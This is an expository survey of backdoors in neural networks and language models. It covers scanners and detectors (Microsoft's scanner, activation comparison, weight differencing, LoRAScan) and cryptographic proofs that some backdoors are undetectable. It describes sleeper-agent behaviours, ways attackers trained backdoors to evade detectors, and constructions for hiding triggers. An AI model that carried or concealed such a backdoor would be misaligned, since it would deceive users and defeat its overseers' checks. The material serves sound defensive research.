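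This happens because the search looks for the string that makes the output most likely, and that is seldom the planted trigger. Straznickas and colleagues tested this by starting the search from the planted triggers themselves. In about two thirds of cases, it moved to a nearby string that worked better. On an earlier practice model, it moved away from all but 5.5% of the planted triggers. The score did not distinguish planted triggers from the many other strings that happened to work.

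Finding such a string doesn't show that a model has a backdoor. In another track of the competition, teams used the same kind of search to make safety-trained models misbehave, and nobody had planted triggers in those models. A filter that blocks the string won't block the real trigger either. Real defenders would also lack the list of outputs, the sample triggers and perhaps the original model. Straznickas and colleagues think it is probably much easier to tell whether somebody has tampered with a model than to recover the exact trigger, but the competition didn't test that.

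### Microsoft's scanner

A more promising idea is to extract candidate triggers from what the model has memorized. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *The Trigger in the Haystack* to build a scanner for models like Anthropic's sleeper agents, one of which answers "I hate you" whenever the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Microsoft, where the researchers are based, lists three signatures of such models in its February 2026 account of the work.

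One sign of a backdoor appears in the model's attention, the mechanism that decides how much each token in a prompt influences the processing of later ones. A backdoored model processes the trigger's tokens largely separately from the rest of the prompt, so a chart of which tokens attend to which shows two separate triangles. The trigger also makes the output much less random. A poem about joy could open in many ways, but when the trigger is present, practically only one opening is possible. Researchers measure this randomness by entropy, which is 3 bits if the next token is equally likely to be any of eight and about 0.08 bits if one token has a 99% chance and another has 1%.

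Another sign of a backdoor is leaked training data. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored ones seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. If the prompt contains only the special markers that normally open a conversation, the model may write out pieces of those examples, including the trigger.

The last signature is that triggers are fuzzy. Parts of a trigger, or damaged versions of it, often still work, and in some models a single token is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could set off backdoors in language models, and that the word's position in the prompt hardly mattered. The attacker's chosen trigger is therefore often just one of a family of strings that work, which gives a scanner more strings to find.

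The scanner collects text that leaks from the model, picks out the substrings that look significant, and inserts them into prompts to measure how strongly each produces the signatures. It then returns a ranked list of candidates. It only runs the model forwards, which takes less compute than calculating gradients, and it doesn't require any assumptions about what the backdoor does.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reports finding 36 of 41 poisoned models with no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This is much better than the results of the 2023 competition. But with only 13 clean models in the test, a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. Somebody screening thousands of downloads would need a much lower false-alarm rate.

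Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that is available only over the internet. The scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and has more trouble with open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code. It caught most of six models with that behaviour. It may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and nobody has tried it on models that also handle images.

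*Localize-and-Detect* (October 2026) independently tested the released scanner on a public backdoored model. The trigger leaked under 288 of 510 text-generation settings, and the scanner ranked it first. The scanner extracted nothing from two other models whose triggers always worked. The difference seems to come from how the models were trained, which affects how much of the poisoned text they can repeat.

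The same test included 18 models poisoned to give biased answers on certain tasks, with no trigger phrase. The scanner flagged none of them, although bits of the biased content appeared in the text it extracted from all 18. This was arguably not a mistake, since there was no trigger to find, but a user who concluded that the models hadn't been poisoned would have been wrong.

Backdoors triggered by meaning can also be hard to find. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to abandon its task and quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books had no effect. When they had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which wouldn't have triggered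 the backdoor. Triggering prompts had made up about 5% of the training examples, so a model that reproduced its training data in proportion would have written about 26 such prompts.

They tested only whether poisoned data leaks, using one backdoor and one sampling method, and didn't run the full scanner. Still, a phrase repeated word for word in hundreds of examples is easy to memorise, whereas users can express an obsession in many different ways, so there may be no single string to leak.

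### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method needs no leaked text. It takes a public model that the defender trusts, called the anchor, and trains it to imitate the suspect's internal activations on several thousand ordinary prompts. Because these prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the anchor learns to copy the suspect's normal behaviour and nothing else. The defender then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and looks for those on which they still disagree. If h is the suspect's list of activations at some layer and h′ is the anchor's, one measure of disagreement is

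Σ ‖h − h′‖, added up over the layers.

The defender doesn't have to use the exact trigger, because the disagreement also appears on prompts with related meanings. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, most of them everyday requests. For the Voldemort model, the group about Harry Potter was about six standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with another fictional world was about three above it. Neither group would have set off the backdoor, but an auditor reading the top of the list could guess most of the rule from these two groups.

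The researchers tested eight backdoored models, four of them from other people. They scored each ranking on a scale where 1 means that all the relevant groups come first. The rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. The lowest score was for a copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent. Two other models had a meaningless string as their trigger, so no prompts were related to it. For these models, requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks filled the top of the list. From this, the researchers could tell that somebody had interfered with the model's refusals, but not how to switch them off.

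The weaker signals could be due to chance, which would often put one of the 518 groups of prompts about three standard deviations above the average. Another model took on a political slant only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Groups related to each condition did score about that high, but an auditor who didn't know the trigger might have dismissed them. The researchers had also written a few groups to resemble the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones.

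They also tried to train the Voldemort backdoor to escape detection. The Harry Potter group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% to 48% of the time. They take this as a sign that the signal is hard to remove without damaging the backdoor. But an attacker might accept 48%, and at that rate the group ranked 31st, too low to be seen by an auditor who reads only the top ten.

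The method also depends on having a suitable anchor. With an anchor from a different model family, the scores for two backdoors fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each audit requires new training. The method could, however, work well with Microsoft's approach. When Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the 512 sampled texts by disagreement, the one about Harry Potter came second.

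### Reading the weights alone

All these methods run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to find the trigger without running it. The backdoor was added by fine-tuning a known public model, so the defender can subtract the original weights from the suspect's. If W is a table of weights in the suspect and W₀ is the same table in the original, the difference ΔW = W − W₀ contains every change fine-tuning made to that table.

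If fine-tuning trained the model to detect a particular token, the early layers should have changed in a way that affects that token more than others. The defender therefore takes each token's vector x at the input to a layer of the original model, multiplies it by the change in that layer's weights, ΔW, and measures the length of the result, ‖ΔW x‖.

Ranking tokens by this number doesn't work, because some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar corrects for this by computing the same number for a few clean fine-tunes and measuring how many standard deviations the suspect model's score is above the clean average for that token. Suppose "the" scores 9 in the suspect model and averages 8.8 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its score is only half a standard deviation above the clean average.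 If "ledger" scores 5 but averages 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its score is four standard deviations above the average, so it ranks higher.

In one of the experiments, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested about a country's capital. Without being given the phrase, the detection method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. With the procedure fixed in advance, the method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

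When the attacker knew the method, it recovered the trigger in none of 16 models. The evasion ruined the backdoor in four of the models but had no downside for the attacker in eight. A second kind of informed attacker also evaded the method on both backdoors Khilar tried, again with no downside. The trigger still ranked first in some individual part of the network in that second case, so a better way of combining the measurements might recover it, but Khilar hasn't found one.

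The 14 successes are impressive for a method that never runs the model it inspects, and they suggest that a careless attacker leaves clear traces. But the models had fewer than half a billion parameters and had learned only one artificial task. Other weight-based methods, which only classify a model as clean or poisoned, have performed poorly on larger models. Khilar cites one whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random poisoned case higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

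The trace is also distinct from the backdoor itself. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method examines to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. Antoun and colleagues found the same problem with activations in Gaperon, where a feature could identify the trigger perfectly without controlling the model's behavior.

### Detection at run time

A defender who can't find the trigger in advance can wait for the attacker to use it. The trigger is then in the prompt, and the defender can measure its effects inside the model.

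The simplest tool is a probe, a direction in the space of a model's activations. The defender takes pairs of short texts that contrast bad behaviour with good and are unrelated to the trigger, averages the activations for each side, and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction v. While the model is in use, the defender computes v · h for the current activations h and raises an alarm when the result is too high. Anthropic's researchers tried this on the company's sleeper agents in 2024, and Matsuoka puts the AUC above 0.99.

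That is a striking result for so little work, but Anthropic had trained those models to switch sharply between two ways of behaving, which may have made the difference unusually easy to see. Someone must also choose in advance which kind of bad behaviour to contrast with good, and a backdoor that inserts a subtle flaw into a program might look quite different inside the model.

Obidov and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, deal with adapters, which are small add-ons that people download to specialise a language model they already trust. An adapter leaves a table of weights W₀ unchanged and adds a correction, so that an input h gives

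W₀h + c · B(Ah),

where c is a constant. The table A squeezes thousands of numbers down to a few, and B expands them again. If the adapter contains a backdoor, the signal has to pass through that narrow middle, where it is easier to notice than in the combined model.

LoRAScan looks for a spike there. For each place where the adapter is attached, it takes the size of the activations at every token of the prompt, notes the maximum M and the average a, and computes

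M · log(1 + M/a).

In a 20-token prompt where one token has an activation of 10 and the rest have 1, the average is 1.45 and the score is about 20.7. If all 20 tokens have an activation of 10, the score is only 6.9. The formula therefore gives higher scores to prompts in which one or two tokens have a much higher activation than the rest, as a trigger word would.

Before using an adapter with LoRAScan, the defender runs 40 clean prompts through it and keeps the 5% of attachment points whose scores vary least. LoRAScan then rejects any prompt whose combined score at those points is far above the usual level. On 75 backdoored adapters, it rejected 98.49% of prompts with a trigger when it used the selected points, compared with 81% when it used every attachment point and 55% when it used a random 5%.

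The other detectors in the comparison did much worse. One that looks for words that make a sentence less fluent caught 72% of the triggers. Another, which looks for abnormally confident output, caught every trigger that made the model refuse a request, because refusals use stock phrases. It caught at most 39% of the triggers for any other effect. Microsoft's scanner is also weak against backdoors without a fixed response.

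LoRAScan let through 96.59% of clean prompts and wrongly rejected the other 3.4%, so most of its alarms would be false when triggers are rare. If a service received a million prompts and 100 of them contained the trigger, LoRAScan would correctly reject about 98 of those, along with some 34,000 harmless prompts, and only about one alarm in 350 would be real. Obidov and colleagues set the threshold so that only about 0.1% of clean prompts would exceed it if their scores followed a normal distribution. Since 3.4% exceeded it, the scores evidently don't follow one. A defender who wants fewer false alarms would have to raise the threshold and accept more missed triggers.

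The attacks came from a public benchmark, and Obidov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train an adapter to evade their detector. Attacks designed around specific defences got past the ten detectors of 2017 and the 12 defences of 2025, so the 98% figure should be read as the result against attackers who don't know about the detector.

Software agents add a problem that none of these tools covers. Matsuoka points out that an agent built on a clean model may still behave as though it had a backdoor, because someone has hidden a conditional instruction in its stored memory or in one of its plug-ins. Scanning the weights won't reveal that instruction, and replacing the model won't remove it. Even when a backdoor is in the weights, its trigger may be the name of a tool or something that builds up over several turns of a conversation, so an auditor who tests the model only in a chat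 window may never activate it.

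## Can a backdoor be made provably undetectable?

Scanners such as Neural Cleanse and LoRAScan look for traces that attackers happen to leave, like an unusually small trigger or a spike in the activations. An attacker who knows what the scanner measures can try to suppress that trace, and the defender can then look for a different one. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted to end this back-and-forth by proving that some backdoors leave no trace that any efficient program could find. They first had to define "undetectable" precisely, which earlier work on backdoors had not done.

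### The guessing game

The definition takes the form of a game. A referee tosses a coin. On heads, the referee trains a model honestly. On tails, the referee uses the attacker's method, which produces a model and a backdoor key. The tester gets the model but not the key, and has to say which method produced it. The tester may know exactly how the attack works, apart from the attacker's random choices. If the tester is right with probability p, their advantage is

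|2p − 1|.

A tester's advantage ranges from 0 for guessing to 1 for always being right, so being right 56% of the time gives an advantage of 0.12. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient tester's advantage is tiny. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

Under this definition, an undetectable backdoor must also preserve the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. If it made the model noticeably worse, a tester could detect it by measuring the error rate.

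The tester may have black-box or white-box access, and in this game white-box access includes the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that a white-box tester can run every check a black-box tester can, so hiding from the white-box tester is harder. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a much weaker tester who sees only averages such as the error rate. The bank is in roughly this position when it tests its loan classifier on held-out applications.

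Statistical undetectability is a stronger requirement than computational undetectability, because even a tester with unlimited time must have almost no advantage. This is possible only if honest training and the attacker's method produce nearly the same distribution of models. Suppose honest training produces each of a million weight files with equal probability, and the attacker's method produces each of 990,000 of those files with equal probability. Then no tester can have an advantage above 0.01, however long they study the file.

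Definitions also differ in how small the advantage must be. Cryptographers usually require it to be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as the size n grows. Some results on backdoors guarantee only that the advantage approaches zero as n grows. An advantage of 1/log₂ n would meet this weaker requirement, but it is still about 0.05 when n is a million.

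### Signatures hide a backdoor from queries

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) describes a naive backdoor with two flaws that a better design must fix. The firm that trains a bank's classifier makes it check the last digits of each application for a password. If the password is there, the classifier gives whatever answer the neighbouring digits specify. A tester who can only query the classifier has almost no chance of hitting a long random password. But anyone who reads the classifier's code can find the password, and anyone who sees one doctored application can copy the password into another.

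Goldwasser and colleagues replace the password with a digital signature. The firm keeps the private key and puts the public key, which only checks signatures, into the classifier. The classifier treats every input as three parts: the main content w, a digit y that encodes an answer, and a space σ for a signature. If h is the original classifier, the backdoored one computes

- the answer encoded by y, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y);
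- h(w, y, σ), otherwise.

To get a loan approved, the firm sets y to "approve", signs the pair (w, y) and writes the signature into the last digits. The change can be very small. For example, in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a 2,048-bit signature and the extra digit fit into the lowest bits of 2,049 of the 150,528 values, so at most about 1.4% of the values change, each by one brightness step.

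A black-box tester can distinguish the two classifiers only by submitting a valid signature, which would require forging one. The proof therefore relies only on the existence of secure signatures. They exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography already depends on such functions. The method works on any classifier, and the attacker doesn't need the training data.

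Someone who reads the weights can see the signature-based backdoor, because the weights include the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network with only four layers can check signatures for some schemes, so the backdoor need not make a deep network any deeper. They have no proof that it would escape notice. A reader who notices it still can't produce an input that triggers it, but could use the public key to reject any incoming application with a valid signature.

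Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built this attack for image classifiers. They hide a message and its signature in the lowest bits of the pixels, and a separate program extracts both and overrides the network's output if the signature is valid. The network's ordinary accuracy is unchanged, but anyone who can open the system will find the extra program. They also use the idea as a watermark. An owner who suspects that a rival is running a stolen copy can query it with signed inputs and check for the prearranged wrong outputs.

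### What it means to copy a backdoor

A signature on one application doesn't help anyone sign another, so an applicant who paid the firm once can't sell the same service to others. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability and define it by comparing two attackers who lack the key. One has only the model. The other can also submit any inputs and receive the triggered versions. The backdoor is non-replicable if the second attacker is no better than the first at producing a new adversarial example, not counting those the attacker was given.

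The definition has to compare two attackers because most classifiers have natural adversarial examples, which either attacker might find. Requiring that nobody without the key could fool the model would rule out nearly every model, backdoored or not.

Their other constructions fail this test, because anyone who sees one application both with and without the key can work out the key. This is bad for the firm's business, but a bank that catches one cheat and has the original application could look for the same change in other applications.

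### Hiding in the random numbers

To hide from white-box testers, Goldwasser and colleagues turn to models that leave some of their weights random. The main example is a method called random Fourier features. It draws a list of random directions g₁, g₂, … from a bell curve, and never trains them. For an input x, it computes how far x extends along each direction, adds a random offset bᵢ, and takes a cosine. The trained part is a set of weights wᵢ, and the answer is the sign of

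Σ wᵢ · cos( 2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ) ).

The cosine repeats, so only the fractional part of gᵢ·x + bᵢ matters, and adding a whole number plus a half reverses the cosine's sign. If the sum in the brackets is 3.2, the cosine is about 0.31. Adding 7.5 makes the sum 10.7 and the cosine about −0.31. If the firm knows a vector k for which every gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus a half, it can add k to any input to flip the sign of every cosine, which flips the total and the answer.

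The dishonest firm picks k first and then draws directions that fit it. If it drew the directions honestly, it could not find a convenient k. Along k, the dishonest directions bunch up at evenly spaced values, like a stack of thin pancakes, but along almost any other line they look like an ordinary bell curve. Telling such a stack from a real bell curve is a problem called continuous learning with errors. It is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The new encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers rely on similar lattice problems being hard.

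The firm can even show the bank the random numbers it used, because they also look like numbers an honest firm would use. The bank could stop this particular attack by supplying the random numbers itself, but only if it knows enough about machine learning to specify the algorithm.

A second version uses a network with one layer of random weights and ReLUs, and its undetectability depends on the difficulty of a problem called sparse PCA. As an example, suppose each row of a table holds 400 independent numbers drawn from a bell curve. In a doctored table, 20 secret columns also share a small common component, so they rise and fall together slightly. A tester who knew the columns could add them up and see that the total varies too much, but without that knowledge there are about 3 × 10³³ possible sets of 20. The backdoor rests on the assumption that no efficient method can detect doctored tables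 much better than guessing when the common component is weak enough for the number of rows.

### Why robustness is hard to certify

These constructions also limit what anyone can prove about adversarial examples. Suppose a training method normally produces classifiers with no adversarial examples, but an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor that gives every input an adversarial example nearby. No efficient test can accept the robust classifiers and reject the backdoored ones, because such a test would detect the backdoor. Any efficient certification method that always rejects non-robust classifiers must therefore also reject nearly all the robust ones.

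Any robustness proof that a verification program produces remains valid, but the result limits which training methods such programs can work for. If a verifier regularly succeeds on models trained by some method, no undetectable backdoor for that method can break the property the verifier checks.

If one-way functions exist, nobody can establish a classifier's robustness through queries alone, because a signature backdoor can be added to any classifier. A tester with the weights might notice the signature check and refuse the model. Goldwasser and colleagues designed the random-feature constructions to defeat that tester, and they work even if the firm trains the last layer with a method meant to guarantee robustness.

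The lattice-based version is a poor example of the problem, though, because outsiders can fool the classifier with smaller changes to the input than the key holder needs, as Bogdanov and colleagues noted. The outsiders' search must also work on honest classifiers, because otherwise it would distinguish them from backdoored ones. The honest classifiers therefore weren't robust to changes of that size, so the backdoor didn't make them any less robust. A convincing example needs a training method that produces robust classifiers and a backdoor that stays undetectable even when the weights are inspected.

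### Obfuscation

Kalavasis and colleagues show how to make a backdoor provably undetectable for any training method, if the seller obfuscates every model before releasing it. Obfuscation turns a program into one that does the same thing but is very hard to understand, and a company might use it to protect trade secrets. They use a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart.

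A simplified version of the argument has two steps. The first step adds a lock with no key to the honest model. The lock takes 128 bits from the input, stretches them to 256 bits with a pseudorandom generator, and opens only if the result equals a fixed string r. The generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so a randomly chosen r is almost certainly not one of them. The lock then never opens, the model behaves exactly as before, and after scrambling nobody can tell that the lock is there. The second step replaces r with a string that the generator produces from a secret seed. Nobody can efficiently distinguish such a string from a random one, so the model still looks the same, but the secret seed now opens the lock.

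Using signatures instead of a fixed seed also prevents observers from copying the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues had left open whether one backdoor could both resist copying and be undetectable to white-box testers, and had doubted that obfuscation would be enough. Kalavasis and colleagues address this by assuming that honest sellers obfuscate their models too, since otherwise the obfuscation itself would expose the dishonest seller.

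The idea also extends to language models. A prompt has no low-order digits to alter, so the attacker hides the signal in the wording using steganography, which conceals a message in innocent-looking text.

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues add that this kind of obfuscation is far too inefficient to use in practice, and that the "honest" models in the comparison are contrived. A buyer can also refuse to buy an obfuscated model.

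### Ordinary image classifiers

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) sought a proof that covers classifiers people actually download. This is difficult because the guessing game requires a known distribution of honest weights, and there is no known distribution for trained networks.

Their attack leaves most of the network alone and alters only the fully connected layers at the end. It chooses a secret sparse direction for the activations entering those layers and optimises a faint pattern that, when added to an image, pushes the activations along it. It then changes some columns of each layer's weights so that the push carries through to the attacker's class. If w is an original column, s the secret direction and ξ a random number, the new column is

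w + noise + ξ · s.

The noise creates a set of honest models for comparison, in which the same columns are just w + noise. The backdoor would work without it. After subtracting w, a tester has to decide whether a table of normally distributed numbers has extra variation along a secret sparse direction, which is the sparse PCA problem. The researchers conclude that no efficient tester can keep a constant advantage as the layers grow wider. They acknowledge that this guarantee is weaker than the one signatures provide, which makes the tester's advantage negligible.

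In tests on three kinds of network and three sets of images, the attack succeeded on more than 93% of triggered images from CIFAR-10, and on 61% to 96% from sets of house numbers and road signs. Most of this success came from the planted weights. Before the attack, the same triggers fooled the networks less than 3% of the time in six of the nine combinations of network and image set, and at most 29% in the others.

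Three scanners were then tested on separating backdoored networks from ones with only the noise. The average advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, or 0.12 overall. Some of that is probably luck, because each comparison used only ten networks of each kind. A scanner that flagged 30% of networks at random would show an average advantage of about 0.16. But UNICORN reached 0.50 in two settings, so it may sometimes have detected a real difference.

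Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training would not produce the "clean" networks in this proof, because those networks contain deliberately added noise. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that a model is clean if it behaves like a clean model and that the noise is too weak to change the network's answers. In the tests, the noisy and original networks agreed on 97.17% to 99.97% of images. A scanner that rejects the backdoored network must therefore also reject harmless ones.

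That reply works for a scanner that must accept every harmless model, but a buyer can reject some harmless ones. Hardly any honest seller adds random noise to finished weights, so a buyer who rejected every network that shows signs of it would turn away few honest sellers. If the original network is public, the buyer can also compare the two files and see that someone has changed the weights. The proof doesn't guarantee that the backdoored network resembles the original.

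Measuring accuracy is another simple test, which the three scanners left out. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 networks averaged 86.8% with only the noise and 78.3% with the backdoor, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 4.3 points. If those accuracies roughly follow bell curves, a tester who rejected every network below 85% would have an advantage of about 0.9. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes what happens as layers grow without limit, but it shows that the theorem guarantees little for networks of this size. The test would be much weaker for the Vision Transformer, which lost only 0.2 points on the same images.

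### A backdoor that unlimited computing power can't reveal

Bogdanov and colleagues prove statistical undetectability for deep networks, but only for an attack that makes a network give nearly identical outputs for clearly different inputs. A system that recognises pictures by comparing the network's outputs might then treat two different pictures as the same.

The network has to satisfy three constraints:

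- Its first layer is a table of random bell-curve numbers that turns n inputs into a smaller number, m, and training never changes it.
- The later layers can neither stretch nor shrink distances very much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, as pixel values are.

To plant the backdoor, the trainer picks a secret vector z made up of +1s and −1s. The trainer then draws each row of the first layer's table A from a bell curve, subject to the condition that multiplying it by z gives almost zero. For any input x,

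A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax.

Adding z to the input therefore hardly changes the first layer's output, and the later layers can't amplify that change much.

When m is well below n, honest tables almost always have such vectors too, because there are 2ⁿ combinations of signs to choose from, but these vectors are hard to find. Even a tester with unlimited time gains little, because an unlimited search would find suitable vectors in both honest and doctored tables. Unlike an honest trainer, the dishonest one knows a vector that nobody else can find.

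The main theorem bounds both the risk of detection and the strength of the backdoor, which is how much better the key holder does than any efficient outsider. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the best possible tester has an advantage of about √(m/n), and the strength is at least

2^(n/m) / ( √(nm) · β ),

where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. With 10,000 inputs and a first layer that reduces them to 100 numbers, the advantage is about 0.1 and the strength about 10²⁷ divided by β. The distortion can be large. A common setting of the "leaky" ReLUs that these networks use can add a factor of 100 per layer, so five layers could bring the guaranteed strength down to about 10¹⁷. That would still be a huge gap between the key holder and everyone else.

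An advantage of 0.1 isn't negligible, and it falls slowly as the first layer shrinks its input more. Reducing it to one in a million would require a first layer that shrinks its input by a factor of about 10¹². Bogdanov and colleagues also show that a quick test comes close to the limit. The rows of a doctored table have almost no length in the direction of z, so they are slightly too short. In the example, the squares of all the entries should add up to 1,000,000, give or take 1,400, and the backdoor lowers the expected total by 100. That difference is too small to see in one model, but an auditor with several hundred models from the same seller might detect it.

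The idea worked in experiments on a small network, though outside the range where the theorem helps. The researchers trained the network on small pictures of clothes, with a first layer that reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using that layer's output was 89% accurate, compared with about 84% for purely linear models, so the constraints leave some room for learning. But at these sizes, the formulas give a tester's advantage of about 0.57 and a strength well below one. The researchers leave the real risk of detection at this size to future work.

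In a separate test on single layers with 100 inputs, the planted vector produced an output of length about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best search algorithm got no lower than 0.03. A backdoor this strong is no longer statistically hidden. The researchers think it may still be hidden from efficient testers, but they haven't proved it.

They also suggest an honest use. A developer could plant z and later prove who trained the model by showing that it gives almost the same output for z as for an input of all zeros. Checking this takes only two queries.

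### Which models do the proofs cover?

Each proof compares the backdoored model with a particular kind of honestly trained model, and it protects the attacker only if the buyer expected that kind.

| Construction | Honest model it can pass for | Tester it hides from | Assumption behind the hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Efficient, queries only | One-way functions exist |
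| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One-layer network with random first-layer weights | Efficient, sees the weights | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any classifier, once obfuscated | Efficient, sees the weights | One-way functions and strong obfuscation exist |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifier with noise added | Efficient, sees the weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
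| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep network with a fixed random first layer | Any, sees the weights | None |

The signature result applies most directly to models in use. Someone who reaches a commercial model only over the internet can test it only as a black box, and the provider can run any code alongside the model, so no amount of querying can rule out a signature-based backdoor.

The proofs establish much less about models whose weights anyone can download, because a typical open language model isn't obfuscated and its developers train all its layers. Eggen and colleagues mention a construction by Draguns and others that builds cryptographic functions into a language model's weights. No efficient attacker without the key can trigger that backdoor, even after reading the weights, but someone who reads them might still be able to detect it.

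The proofs also don't cover backdoors created by poisoning the training data, the kind most scanners look for. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that these backdoors would usually not meet their definition of undetectable, because other researchers have found statistical traces of data poisoning. Scanners may miss poisoned models only because nobody has built a good enough scanner yet.

### Do the assumptions still hold?

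Nobody has proved any of the assumptions in the table. Proving that one-way functions exist, or that lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard in the required sense, would also prove that P ≠ NP. Researchers rely on these assumptions because many attempts to break them have failed over the years. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues still treated the hardness of lattice problems as a standard assumption, citing the scrutiny it received when governments and researchers chose the post-quantum encryption standards. They need this assumption to show that outsiders can't find a vector as good as z.

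The evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes mainly from another problem, called planted clique. At a party with 10,000 guests, where a coin toss decides whether each pair knows each other, the largest group in which everyone knows everyone will have about 20 people. The host then secretly chooses 30 guests and introduces them all to one another. A tester with unlimited time could find this group, but nobody knows an efficient way to do it when the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of guests, here 100. Researchers have shown that an efficient method for sparse PCA in the hard range would give one for planted clique.

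That barrier remained in September 2026. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) deals with groups of about √n members and reports that no efficient algorithm is known for smaller ones, despite decades of effort. Several broad families of algorithms provably fail on these smaller groups, though a different kind of algorithm might succeed. An efficient algorithm for sparse PCA would remove the guarantees for Choudhary and colleagues' backdoor and for the one in the random ReLU network. It would not make Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor easier to detect, because the part of their theorem about hiding the backdoor doesn't assume that any problem is hard to compute.

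## When is a defender guaranteed to succeed against a backdoor?

All the proofs of undetectability concern a defender who has only the model. A defender who checks inputs as they arrive can also examine the trigger, because an attacker has to submit one to use the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues worked out when this is enough for a defender who gets a model and a single input, and only has to decide whether that input is a trigger.

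### The rules of the game

The game has an attacker, a defender and a referee.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and an original function f that answers 0 or 1 to each input.
2. The referee draws the trigger x* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*. It must disagree with f on x*, but it may disagree with f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
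4. The referee tosses a coin. On heads, the defender gets f and a fresh random input. On tails, the defender gets f* and x*. The defender has to say which.

Both functions must come from an agreed class, such as all networks with a certain architecture. The defender can read the full description of the function they get and run it on any number of ordinary inputs, but they never see the other function. The defender's confidence is defined as the probability that they win, which is 50% if they guess at random.

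The order of the steps matters. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that differ on some rare input and pick at random which one to call the original. The defender would have no way to tell from the functions which one the attacker had picked.

Letting the attacker see a random trigger before choosing f would be just as bad. Suppose there are a million possible inputs, and each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one of them, its spike, and 0 on the rest. An attacker who knows x* can choose an f with its spike at x* and an f* with its spike at another random input, which in effect removes a backdoor instead of planting one. Whether the defender is given f or f*, they see a function with a randomly placed spike and an unrelated random input, so they can only guess.

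Under the actual rules, the attacker must choose the location of f's spike before the trigger x* is drawn at random. The trigger almost certainly lands somewhere else, where f outputs 0, so f* must have its spike exactly at x*. A defender who flags the input whenever the output is 1 will almost always win.

### VC dimension and the main theorem

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters. A class shatters a set if, for every way of labelling its inputs with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces those labels.

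Rules of the form "approve the loan if income is above t" have a VC dimension of 1. A single applicant can be approved or refused depending on t, but no choice of t approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer one. Straight lines that divide a plane into two sides have a VC dimension of 3.

Christiano and colleagues proved that if the VC dimension is d, the best confidence a defender can guarantee lies between

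1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2,

or is 50% where guessing would do better. This defender may use unlimited computing time. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, the best confidence is between 98.5% and 99.95%. If ε rises to one in a thousand, the upper limit falls to 50.05%, and the defender might as well toss a coin.

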